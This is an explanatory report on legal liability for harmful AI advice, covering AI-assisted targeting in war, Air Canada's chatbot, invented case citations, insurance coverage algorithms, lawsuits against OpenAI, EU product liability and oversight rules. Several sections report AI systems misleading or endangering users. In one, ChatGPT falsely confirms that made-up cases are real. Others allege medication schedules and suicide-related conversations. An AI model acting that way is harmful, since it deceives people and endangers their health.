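Negligence means failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but Bo argues that a gross failure can be evidence that the attackers accepted the risk of hitting civilians.

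Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime is disputed. In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Kumar (2026) of Human Rights Watch argues that it is, relying partly on a 2003 ruling by the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The Red Cross's study of customary law takes the same position. But the American military generally reads "willfully" to mean deliberately. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge, so a prosecution under it would be unlikely to succeed, according to Just Security. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court.

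Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, questions whether the tribunals' rulings establish that recklessness is enough. Opinio Juris' *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* (2020) raises a practical objection based on the different role of necessity in targeting. Hardly anything in peacetime justifies knowingly putting a stranger's life at risk, but the law of war permits some attacks that commanders expect to kill civilians, so a broad recklessness standard might turn ordinary military decisions into crimes. The reply is that recklessness covers only unjustified risks, and skipping a check that there was time to make is hard to justify by necessity.

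Lawyers' views of the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, depended on which mental state they thought a war crime requires. Opinio Juris concludes that the attack was not a war crime if the law requires purpose or knowledge, but that the answer is far less certain if recklessness is enough.

### The UN mission's finding on Minab

In September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission relied on interviews, satellite images, videos and an analysis of the munitions. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's finding that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted recklessly.

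The report is not legally binding, and its standard of proof, reasonable grounds, is much lower than a court needs to convict anyone. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. In their statements in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, they attacked the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, and did not address the evidence about the school.

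That is strong evidence of carelessness. The school had been online for years, and the missiles hit on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. More than 100 international law experts based in the United States said in April that the strike probably broke the law, and could be a war crime if evidence of recklessness emerged. CNN later reported that officials ignored warnings about old intelligence. This is evidence of recklessness because it suggests that somebody knew of the risk, but it is not conclusive, since whoever dismissed the warnings may not have realised that they mattered.

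Even lawyers who strongly criticize the war have doubts about the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) calls the American and Israeli attack on Iran an act of aggression but rejects the mission's war crimes analysis. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

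The word "indiscriminate" is one weak point. An indiscriminate attack is one not directed at a specific military objective, but these missiles apparently hit the building the planners had chosen. The mission can answer that the attack was not directed at a military objective because a school is not one. But then every mistaken strike on a civilian building would be indiscriminate, however careful the attackers had been.

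It is also unclear who was reckless. The mission's finding is about "the United States", but criminal courts convict individuals. One analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, other people may have seen the alerts, and whoever approved the strike may have known about neither. Their combined knowledge suggests that the organisation had plenty of warning, but a prosecutor would still have to prove what a particular officer knew.

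### Relying on a system known to make mistakes

Every source of intelligence is sometimes wrong, so a commander is not reckless merely for using a system that makes mistakes. Much depends on how often the system is wrong about the kind of target in question and whether there is a practical way to check its output.

Suppose software marks 100 people as fighters, and tests suggest that ten of them are civilians. Checking a name against an independent source takes ten minutes, and checking all 100 would catch eight of the ten errors. That is about 17 hours of work, which six analysts could finish in a morning. A commander who skips this without an urgent reason has failed to take a feasible precaution. There is also a good argument that this is reckless, because the commander knows that the list contains about ten civilians and that a morning's work would spare most of them. Not knowing which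 ten is no excuse. Someone who shells a town at a high and unjustifiable risk to civilians, an example Kumar quotes from the jurist Antonio Cassese, doesn't know who will die either.

If +972's account is right, the approval of Lavender's list in Gaza would raise this question directly. Minab is different because Maven's error rate for buildings is not public. Suppose it was wrong about one building in 500. An officer who approves a single strike would have good reason to trust it, but a commander who approves 1,000 should expect to hit about two civilian buildings. The duty of precaution can require that commander to improve the checks. Convicting the commander of a crime would be much harder, because lists compiled by hand may contain as many errors.

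The law sets no acceptable error rate. The treaty requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person or a school is civilian, and the Pentagon's manual on the law of war has included a similar presumption since 2023. Neither defines how much doubt triggers the presumption. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* proposes a simpler rule, that no one should base a targeting decision solely on an AI recommendation. This rule is easier to enforce than an error rate, but it would have done little to prevent the Minab strike if the second source had been the same outdated database.

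### Commanders and their subordinates

Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under the commander's effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The statute holds civilian superiors to account only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. Just Security describes this stricter test as the one for military commanders.

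Even under the looser test, a commander would seldom be liable when staff followed bad AI advice. Somebody under the commander must have committed a crime, and software can't commit one. If the officers who approved the strike honestly believed the recommendation, the commander has no crime to answer for, even if the commander should have known that the system used old labels. Commanders can still be guilty through their own orders, for example if they tell staff to skip checks knowing that the list is full of errors.

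Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) raises the concern that the law puts the entire burden on the last operator, who may have had neither the time nor the information to challenge the machine's advice. In war crimes cases, it is more likely that nobody will be convicted, because such an operator has no guilty intent. The concern is better founded for military discipline, where carelessness can be enough for punishment.

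### When the state owes reparation

A state answers for what its armed forces do, whether or not any soldier is guilty. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, to which the United States is a party, requires states to pay compensation when their forces violate its rules. According to Kumar and Human Rights Watch, full reparation includes rehabilitation and other redress as well as money. If American forces failed to take feasible precautions in Minab, the United States owes the victims full reparation even if a court would acquit every officer. This is true whether the mistake began with an analyst or with Maven. Of the existing rules, this one comes closest to the view that organisations should answer for AI advice.

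Compensation for a wrongful strike is hard to collect because countries generally have immunity from claims in one another's courts over what their armed forces do in war, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. Iran brought a case there over Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians on board, without admitting liability.

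### Why the companies are hard to sue

Families of people killed on Flight 655 also sued the companies that built the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed their claims against both the government and the companies. American law bars claims against the government that arise from wartime combat. The court reasoned that the military owes no duty of reasonable care to people it directs force against, and that allowing suits against the manufacturers would impose such a duty indirectly.

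Military suppliers have another defence, from the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). It protects a company from claims about a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned the government of dangers that only the company knew about. The product in that case was a helicopter door. The defence fits a language model less well, because nobody can specify precisely what the model will answer, and its supplier may replace it every few months. A supplier of targeting software might therefore fail with this defence and still win under the combat rule.

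Courts have disagreed about how far the combat rule protects contractors, especially those who depart from military instructions. In 2024 a jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three men who were abused at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. That case began 16 years earlier and concerned the treatment of prisoners, not a product. A family from Minab would also have to prove that the software caused the strike, and the company could reply that the false label came from the government's data.

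Criminal charges against developers are even less likely, because a programmer who improves a ranking model usually does not know which buildings it will rank two years later.

### What discipline and payments have delivered

American military law makes dereliction of duty an offence, and a prosecutor need only prove that a service member neglected a duty they knew about or should have known about. Just Security considers a prosecution for dereliction more realistic than a war crimes trial if investigators can trace the failure in Minab to a particular person. But the offence covers service members, so a civilian analyst who left the database uncorrected probably could not be charged with it.

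Past cases give little reason to expect criminal trials. After Kunduz, the military disciplined 16 people administratively and charged nobody with a crime, according to Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016). The CIA dismissed one officer over the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. Kumar notes that American inquiries into incidents from Belgrade in 1999 to Baghuz, Syria, in 2019 did not investigate them as possible war crimes. The Minab inquiry is also administrative and may never consider whether a war crime occurred.

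Victims' families sometimes receive ex gratia payments, which a government offers without admitting wrongdoing. These payments aren't meant to cover the loss. The United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed in Kunduz, while the settlement for Flight 655 came to about $250,000 for each Iranian victim. Iran's government had taken the airliner case to an international court, whereas the families in Kunduz had to accept what the military offered. Congress has allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on such payments, but the Pentagon made none in 2020.

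### Evidence that only the attacker holds

Satellite photographs can show that a missile hit a school, but not what the person who approved the strike believed. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that, for this reason, the law of war cannot give the public the quick answers it wants after an attack that kills civilians. The UN mission had to reach its conclusion about recklessness without an American reply to its questions or the Pentagon's findings. In American courts, the government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, which may end a case before a judge considers what happened.

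AI could make it easier or harder to establish why a target was chosen. Bo warns that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why an opaque system recommended a target, but also notes that software can log decisions. No one could have produced such a record for a conversation in a 1999 planning room. Armed forces have good reasons to keep these logs secret, because the logs can reveal informants and surveillance methods. Logs that only the attacker is allowed to read don't help victims, but a judge or inspector with a security clearance could read them without publishing them.

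### Paying without proof of fault

The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed a remedy that does not depend on this evidence. Crootof argues that states should be liable for "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the usual remedy is money. Crootof first made the argument in 2016 for autonomous weapons. *War Torts* (2022) broadens the proposal so that states would pay for harm to civilians in armed conflict whether or not the act that caused it was lawful.

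A family from Minab would have to show that an American missile killed their child. They would not need Maven's records, and it would not matter whether the planners' mistake was reasonable. The state would also have a financial reason to correct its databases, though it might be a weak one. The mission counted at least 156 deaths at the school. At the average paid per victim of Flight 655, compensation would total about $39 million, which is very little for the Pentagon.

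Higher payments would strengthen the incentive but make governments less willing to agree, and the states that fight most often would have the most to lose. Some critics also fear that payment would become a licence to kill civilians or a substitute for prosecution. Crootof answers that payment and prosecution can coexist, as they do in domestic law, where someone who commits an assault can go to prison and also owe the victim damages.

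A no-fault rule is harder to justify for a country that is defending itself. The country would have to pay for civilians it killed lawfully while repelling an invasion, and the invader could raise the bill by hiding among civilians. The rule could reduce payments in such cases, but a tribunal would then have to decide who was at fault, which the scheme was meant to avoid. Victims would still have to prove whose weapon caused the harm. On the day of the Minab strike, missiles killed 22 people at and around a sports complex in Lamerd, according to the UN mission. The mission blamed the United States, but US Central Command denies responsibility.

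Compensating war victims on a large scale is feasible. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a United Nations commission paid about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants, who had to show that the invasion caused their losses but not that each act broke the laws of war. But Iraq had lost the war, and the Security Council ordered that the money come from its oil exports. No one could impose that on the United States, which has a veto in the Council. Congress could still set up a smaller program on its own, making a fixed payment for every civilian American forces kill without requiring the family to prove that anyone was at fault.

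## Who answers in law for harmful advice in civilian life

A civilian harmed by bad advice can usually sue in an ordinary court, and the defendant rarely has the immunity or official secrecy that protects an army. The chances of success depend on who gave the advice. A business whose own chatbot misleads a customer has few defences. Doctors, lawyers and insurers who rely on AI owe the same duties as before, though proving a breach can take years. People who ask a general-purpose chatbot what to do have the least certain rights.

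### A refund from Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days, even after travelling. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for about C$1,630 and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused because its rules did not allow claims after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a C$200 coupon. Moffatt declined it and went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia without a lawyer.

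In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the chatbot's wrong answer as negligent misrepresentation, which means misleading someone through carelessness. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The duty was easy to establish because Moffatt was a customer. Air Canada's best argument was that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

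Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument would have failed for a human agent too, since employers are generally liable for what their staff tell customers at work. California has barred a similar defence by statute since January 2026, so a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

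Moffatt won C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 for the difference between the price paid and the reduced fare, plus interest and fees. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The chatbot may have been such a tool, because Air Canada gave no evidence of how it worked and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them. A company that produced a clear term, or put a warning beside every answer, might do better. Small-claims rulings don't bind other courts, though this one rests on ordinary principles that many courts share.

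### Doctors who follow AI, and doctors who ignore it

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. The patient must prove that the doctor did something a reasonably competent colleague would not have done, and that this caused the injury. Courts generally apply the same test when the doctor relied on software. In the earlier blood thinner example, the junior doctor could see that the patient was small and frail, so it would be hard to argue that a competent doctor would have accepted the dose. The patient could also sue the hospital, both as the doctor's employer and for its own decisions about software and staffing.

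Rejecting good advice can also be negligent, and this becomes more likely as accurate tools become a normal part of care. In a 2021 experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor. Real jurors may decide differently because they hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. But if the result holds, a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to follow the AI whenever it recommends the usual treatment, even for a patient who needs something else.

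### Invented court cases

Lawyers' mistakes are easier to prove. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. The airline replied that he had sued too late, and his lawyers answered with a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. When the airline could not find the decisions, the lawyers submitted what they claimed were the texts of those decisions.

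In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges ChatGPT had falsely said had written the fake opinions. He said there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. He punished the lawyers for failing to check the cases and then standing by them after others raised doubts. He also dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

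Penalties like this punish the lawyer without compensating anyone. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were false. The fine went to the court, and the other side's lawyers got nothing, partly because they had not noticed the false quotations either. A client can sue a lawyer for malpractice, but usually has to prove that a competent lawyer would have won the case. Mata would have struggled to prove this because he had sued too late.

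### When a prediction ends a patient's care

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall in 2022. UnitedHealth insured him through Medicare Advantage, a privately run version of the American health programme for older people. His family says that the company stopped paying for his rehabilitation after 19 days of therapy, and that they then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023.

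His estate and other families sued that November. They allege that UnitedHealth overrode doctors' judgement using a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient's care should last by comparing the patient with past patients. The company disputes this. Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, quotes a spokesperson saying that the tool is not used to make coverage decisions.

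The families also allege that more than 90 percent of appealed refusals were overturned, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the first figure does not show that nH Predict was wrong nine times in ten. The low appeal rate may matter more, because if an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 patients and only two appeal, it saves money on the other 998.

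Midpage's case summary *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025) explains that federal Medicare law blocked several of the families' claims, but claims for breach of the insurance contract survived. The insurance documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. For these claims, the families have to prove that UnitedHealth did not give them the kind of decision it had promised, but not that the program was inaccurate or that anybody was careless. If a doctor signed each refusal, the court may have to decide how much a doctor must do for the refusal to count as the doctor's decision.

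In September 2025 a judge refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first exchange of evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents, granting the families' requests fully or partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's report *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The families of the children killed in Minab have no comparable way to make the Pentagon hand over its documents.

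The case is still far from a verdict. On 1 September, the judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order* (2026)). The amendment adds a defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, under which courts can't award damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The families had opposed the amendment because the deadline to amend had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026)).

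A patient who needs therapy next week cannot wait three years for a judgment, so the insurer's appeal process is more useful than a lawsuit. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, not on an algorithm alone.

### People who ask a chatbot themselves

Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in 2026. That October, her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. They allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They say her dose went from 400 milligrams a day to nothing. No court has tested whether this contributed to her death, as EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter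 Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) points out.

Her parents will have to show that the schedule was dangerous and that, without the schedule, she would not have stopped the medicine in much the same way. A saved conversation would help show the danger, but the second point depends on what she wanted before she asked.

Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a similar claim by a Florida pastor. He says that ChatGPT mixed inaccurate medical advice with spiritual guidance, which led him to put off getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. A clot in the leg can cause one, so a chatbot's answer about a painful calf can be very important.

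Many of the other suits concern suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, sued this October. The family's lawyers, at the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law (2026), say that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

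California has put many of these cases before one judge in San Francisco, who can settle their common legal questions together. The group grew from 12 cases in February to 33 by 1 December, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In a separate federal case over two deaths, a judge refused in April to dismiss the suit or pause it until a related state case ended (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). That decision concerned which court should hear the claims and did not address whether OpenAI is liable.

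Courts can sometimes act faster when the danger is ongoing. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions. Within about a week, a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

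State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, citing examples such as dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. A state suing over misleading claims generally doesn't have to prove that a particular answer injured a particular person, which is the hardest part of a family's case.

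### Is a chatbot a product?

In a negligence case, the injured person must prove that the company was careless. Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, even if it took every care. A product can be defective because of its design or because it lacks an adequate warning. The Raines, for instance, argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

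Strict liability covers products, not services. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT is a service and can't be considered a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

One federal judge has already rejected a similar argument. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind the app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become obsessed with the app's chatbots. In May 2025 the judge let her strict liability claim go ahead, treating the app as a product insofar as the claim concerned defects in its design (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025, *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?*). Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

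The distinction between an app's design and the ideas it expresses works well for a missing age check, but less well for advice. In 1991 a federal appeals court considered the case of two people who needed liver transplants after picking and eating mushrooms with the help of a mushroom encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass.

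A chatbot has something in common with both. Like the encyclopedia, it supplies information that the reader can accept or reject, but it also tailors the answer to one person's medicine and symptoms, so the person uses it more like an instrument than a book. Wan's parents could argue that the defect was the lack of a safeguard against writing a schedule for a drug that is dangerous to stop, rather than the idea of reducing a dose. This seems the better way to frame the claim, because engineers can test whether a safeguard works.

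OpenAI could still be liable if ChatGPT were classed as a service, because service providers must take reasonable care. A company whose service resembles a professional's might face a stricter standard. The insurer Nippon Life made a similar argument in March 2026, when it sued OpenAI over a person who had used ChatGPT to conduct their own litigation, alleging, among other things, the unlicensed practice of law (Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*). Plaintiffs can also win claims about design without relying on strict liability. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features (SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*).

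### Is its output speech?

Companies can also invoke the First Amendment, which limits American courts' power to punish speech. In Garcia's case, the judge would not rule, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from most liability for what other people post, but it fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the answer.

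Even protected speakers can be liable for defamation, a false statement to other people that damages someone's reputation. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). But in 2025 the radio host Mark Walters lost a defamation case against OpenAI in Georgia. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court gave weight to the fact that the journalist did not believe it and to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong.

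### Warnings and the user's own choice

Warnings helped OpenAI against Walters because they made it less reasonable to treat the answer as fact, but they may help the company less in an injury case. In its terms, OpenAI tells users not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice, and caps its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the past year. California courts generally don't let a manufacturer use such terms to avoid strict liability to an injured consumer. A general notice that the chatbot makes mistakes also gives users little information about a particular danger. Someone who has just received a confident, week-by-week plan for their own medicine has some reason to assume that the warning applies to other answers.

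The user's own carelessness usually reduces the compensation. If a jury sets the damages at $1 million and finds the user 40 percent at fault, the company pays $600,000. In a few states, a user who was even slightly careless may get nothing for a negligence claim. OpenAI says that Adam Raine broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT's replies included advice to seek help more than 100 times. His parents argue that the company designed ChatGPT in a way that encouraged him to depend on it.

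Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act rather than something the defendant caused, but they make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a duty to prevent it. The user's choice is a weaker defence when the user was a child or severely ill, since the families mainly complain that the chatbot influenced people who could not judge its advice.

### What changes in Europe on 9 December

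The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American courts are still debating. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, whether users install it or access it over the internet. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 rules still cover earlier products, but substantially modified software counts as new.

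If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. But national judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

The main change for victims concerns evidence. They must still prove the harm, the defect and the link between the two, but the directive helps them in several ways:

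- If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it is enough to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

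The company can try to rebut each presumption. A family like Wan's suing under these rules could present the conversation and the medical records, and ask for the tests the company ran on questions about anti-seizure drugs. If the company refused a court order to produce those tests, it would have to prove that its chatbot was not defective. American plaintiffs can already demand documents, as the UnitedHealth case shows, but American law seldom helps them this much in proving the rest of their case.

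A company cannot use its terms to exclude this liability, but the victim's own fault can reduce it. The company can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, though countries may restrict this defence. The defence might work for a kind of failure that nobody had seen before, but it would be hard to use for invented facts or overconfident medical answers, which developers have known about for years.

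In Europe, a chatbot company could argue that its answers are information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. The EU's highest court decided a similar dispute in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. An injured user could reply that a chatbot's answers show how the software works, so a dangerous answer can be evidence of a defect. That reply seems more convincing, but courts have yet to rule on it under the new directive.

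The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money. It also applies mainly to manufacturers, so a patient suing a hospital for careless use of AI must still rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

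### Two American bills that point in opposite directions

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people and attorneys general sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from civil suits over errors when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional used the system to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish how the system works and where it fails, and they would lose the protection if they acted recklessly.

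In the blood thinner example, the first bill would make it easier for the patient to sue the software company. The second, the RISE Act, would leave her to sue the doctor, the pharmacist or the hospital, provided the company had disclosed that its trials included only recently weighed patients. Supporters of the RISE Act can argue that professionals have the training to judge a tool if they know its limits, and that they already carry insurance. But a pharmacist with 90 seconds for each request will not read a technical document, and only the company can make the screen show when the patient was weighed. The publication requirement would be worth having without the immunity.

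### Harms without a practical remedy

Some people have no realistic claim even when the advice was plainly bad.

| Harm | Why the person will probably get nothing |
|---|---|
| A small loss from a company's chatbot | Moffatt won, but it took 15 months, and few people will do that for a few hundred dollars |
| Money lost after free tax or legal advice from a general chatbot | Negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss unless the adviser took responsibility for the advice, and the EU directive excludes it |
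| An illness that doctors find too late | The patient must usually prove that earlier treatment would probably have changed the outcome |
| A friendship or marriage that ends after one-sided advice | The law recognises no such claim against an adviser, human or artificial |
| Injury from a free model that a volunteer released | The EU directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business, and the volunteer may have no money |

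The late diagnosis is the most serious of these. Suppose prompt treatment would have given a patient a 45 percent chance of survival, and a chatbot's reassurance delayed it until the chance was 10 percent. If the patient dies, the family receives nothing under the traditional rule, because the patient would probably have died even with prompt treatment. If the same thing happened to 100 people, about 35 would die because of the advice, and no family could prove that theirs was one of them. Some American states allow compensation for the lost chance, but mostly in malpractice cases against doctors and hospitals.

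Class actions can combine many small losses into one case worth bringing, but OpenAI's American terms require most users to settle disputes individually through arbitration, a private process outside the courts. Those terms do not bind a state attorney general. If the October suits succeed, they could force OpenAI to change how ChatGPT answers medical and tax questions, but people who have already lost money may receive little of any penalty.

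## What human oversight needs in order to work

Rules on human oversight aim to prevent harm, while courts can award damages only after it has happened. Most of these rules let a reviewer refuse an AI recommendation, but few address whether the reviewer has the time and evidence to do so.

### Europe's rules for civilian systems

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses claims for public benefits or sorts emergency patients. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. For face recognition at a distance, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone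 acts on it, though national law can waive this for police and border guards. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence and give them the training, authority and support they need.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

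Even then, the Act will leave gaps. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and requires no evidence beyond the system's own output. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. It also exempts some software that only prepares for a human assessment, unless the software profiles people by using their data to evaluate or predict something about them. A tool that sorts the documents in a benefit claim might therefore be exempt, but one that scores the claimant would not be.

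Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a more limited right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Because the right only covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it by having an official glance at a score and sign the letter.

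In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. Adding a human signature at the end of the process may therefore not be enough to avoid people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The ruling did not define "strongly", so an office that follows its software in 80 cases out of 100 can't be sure whether the ruling applies to it.

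### The Pentagon's rule and its gap

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for weapons, but not for software that only recommends targets. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

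Two drafts of the annual defence bill would each fix one of these problems. The Senate version would write the directive into law, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That would make the directive harder to change but would not by itself extend it to decision support. The House Armed Services Committee's version would direct the Pentagon to set guidelines for AI that supports or "materially influences" decisions on the use of force, including target development. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight by Congress but thinks it will be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the tools improve (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

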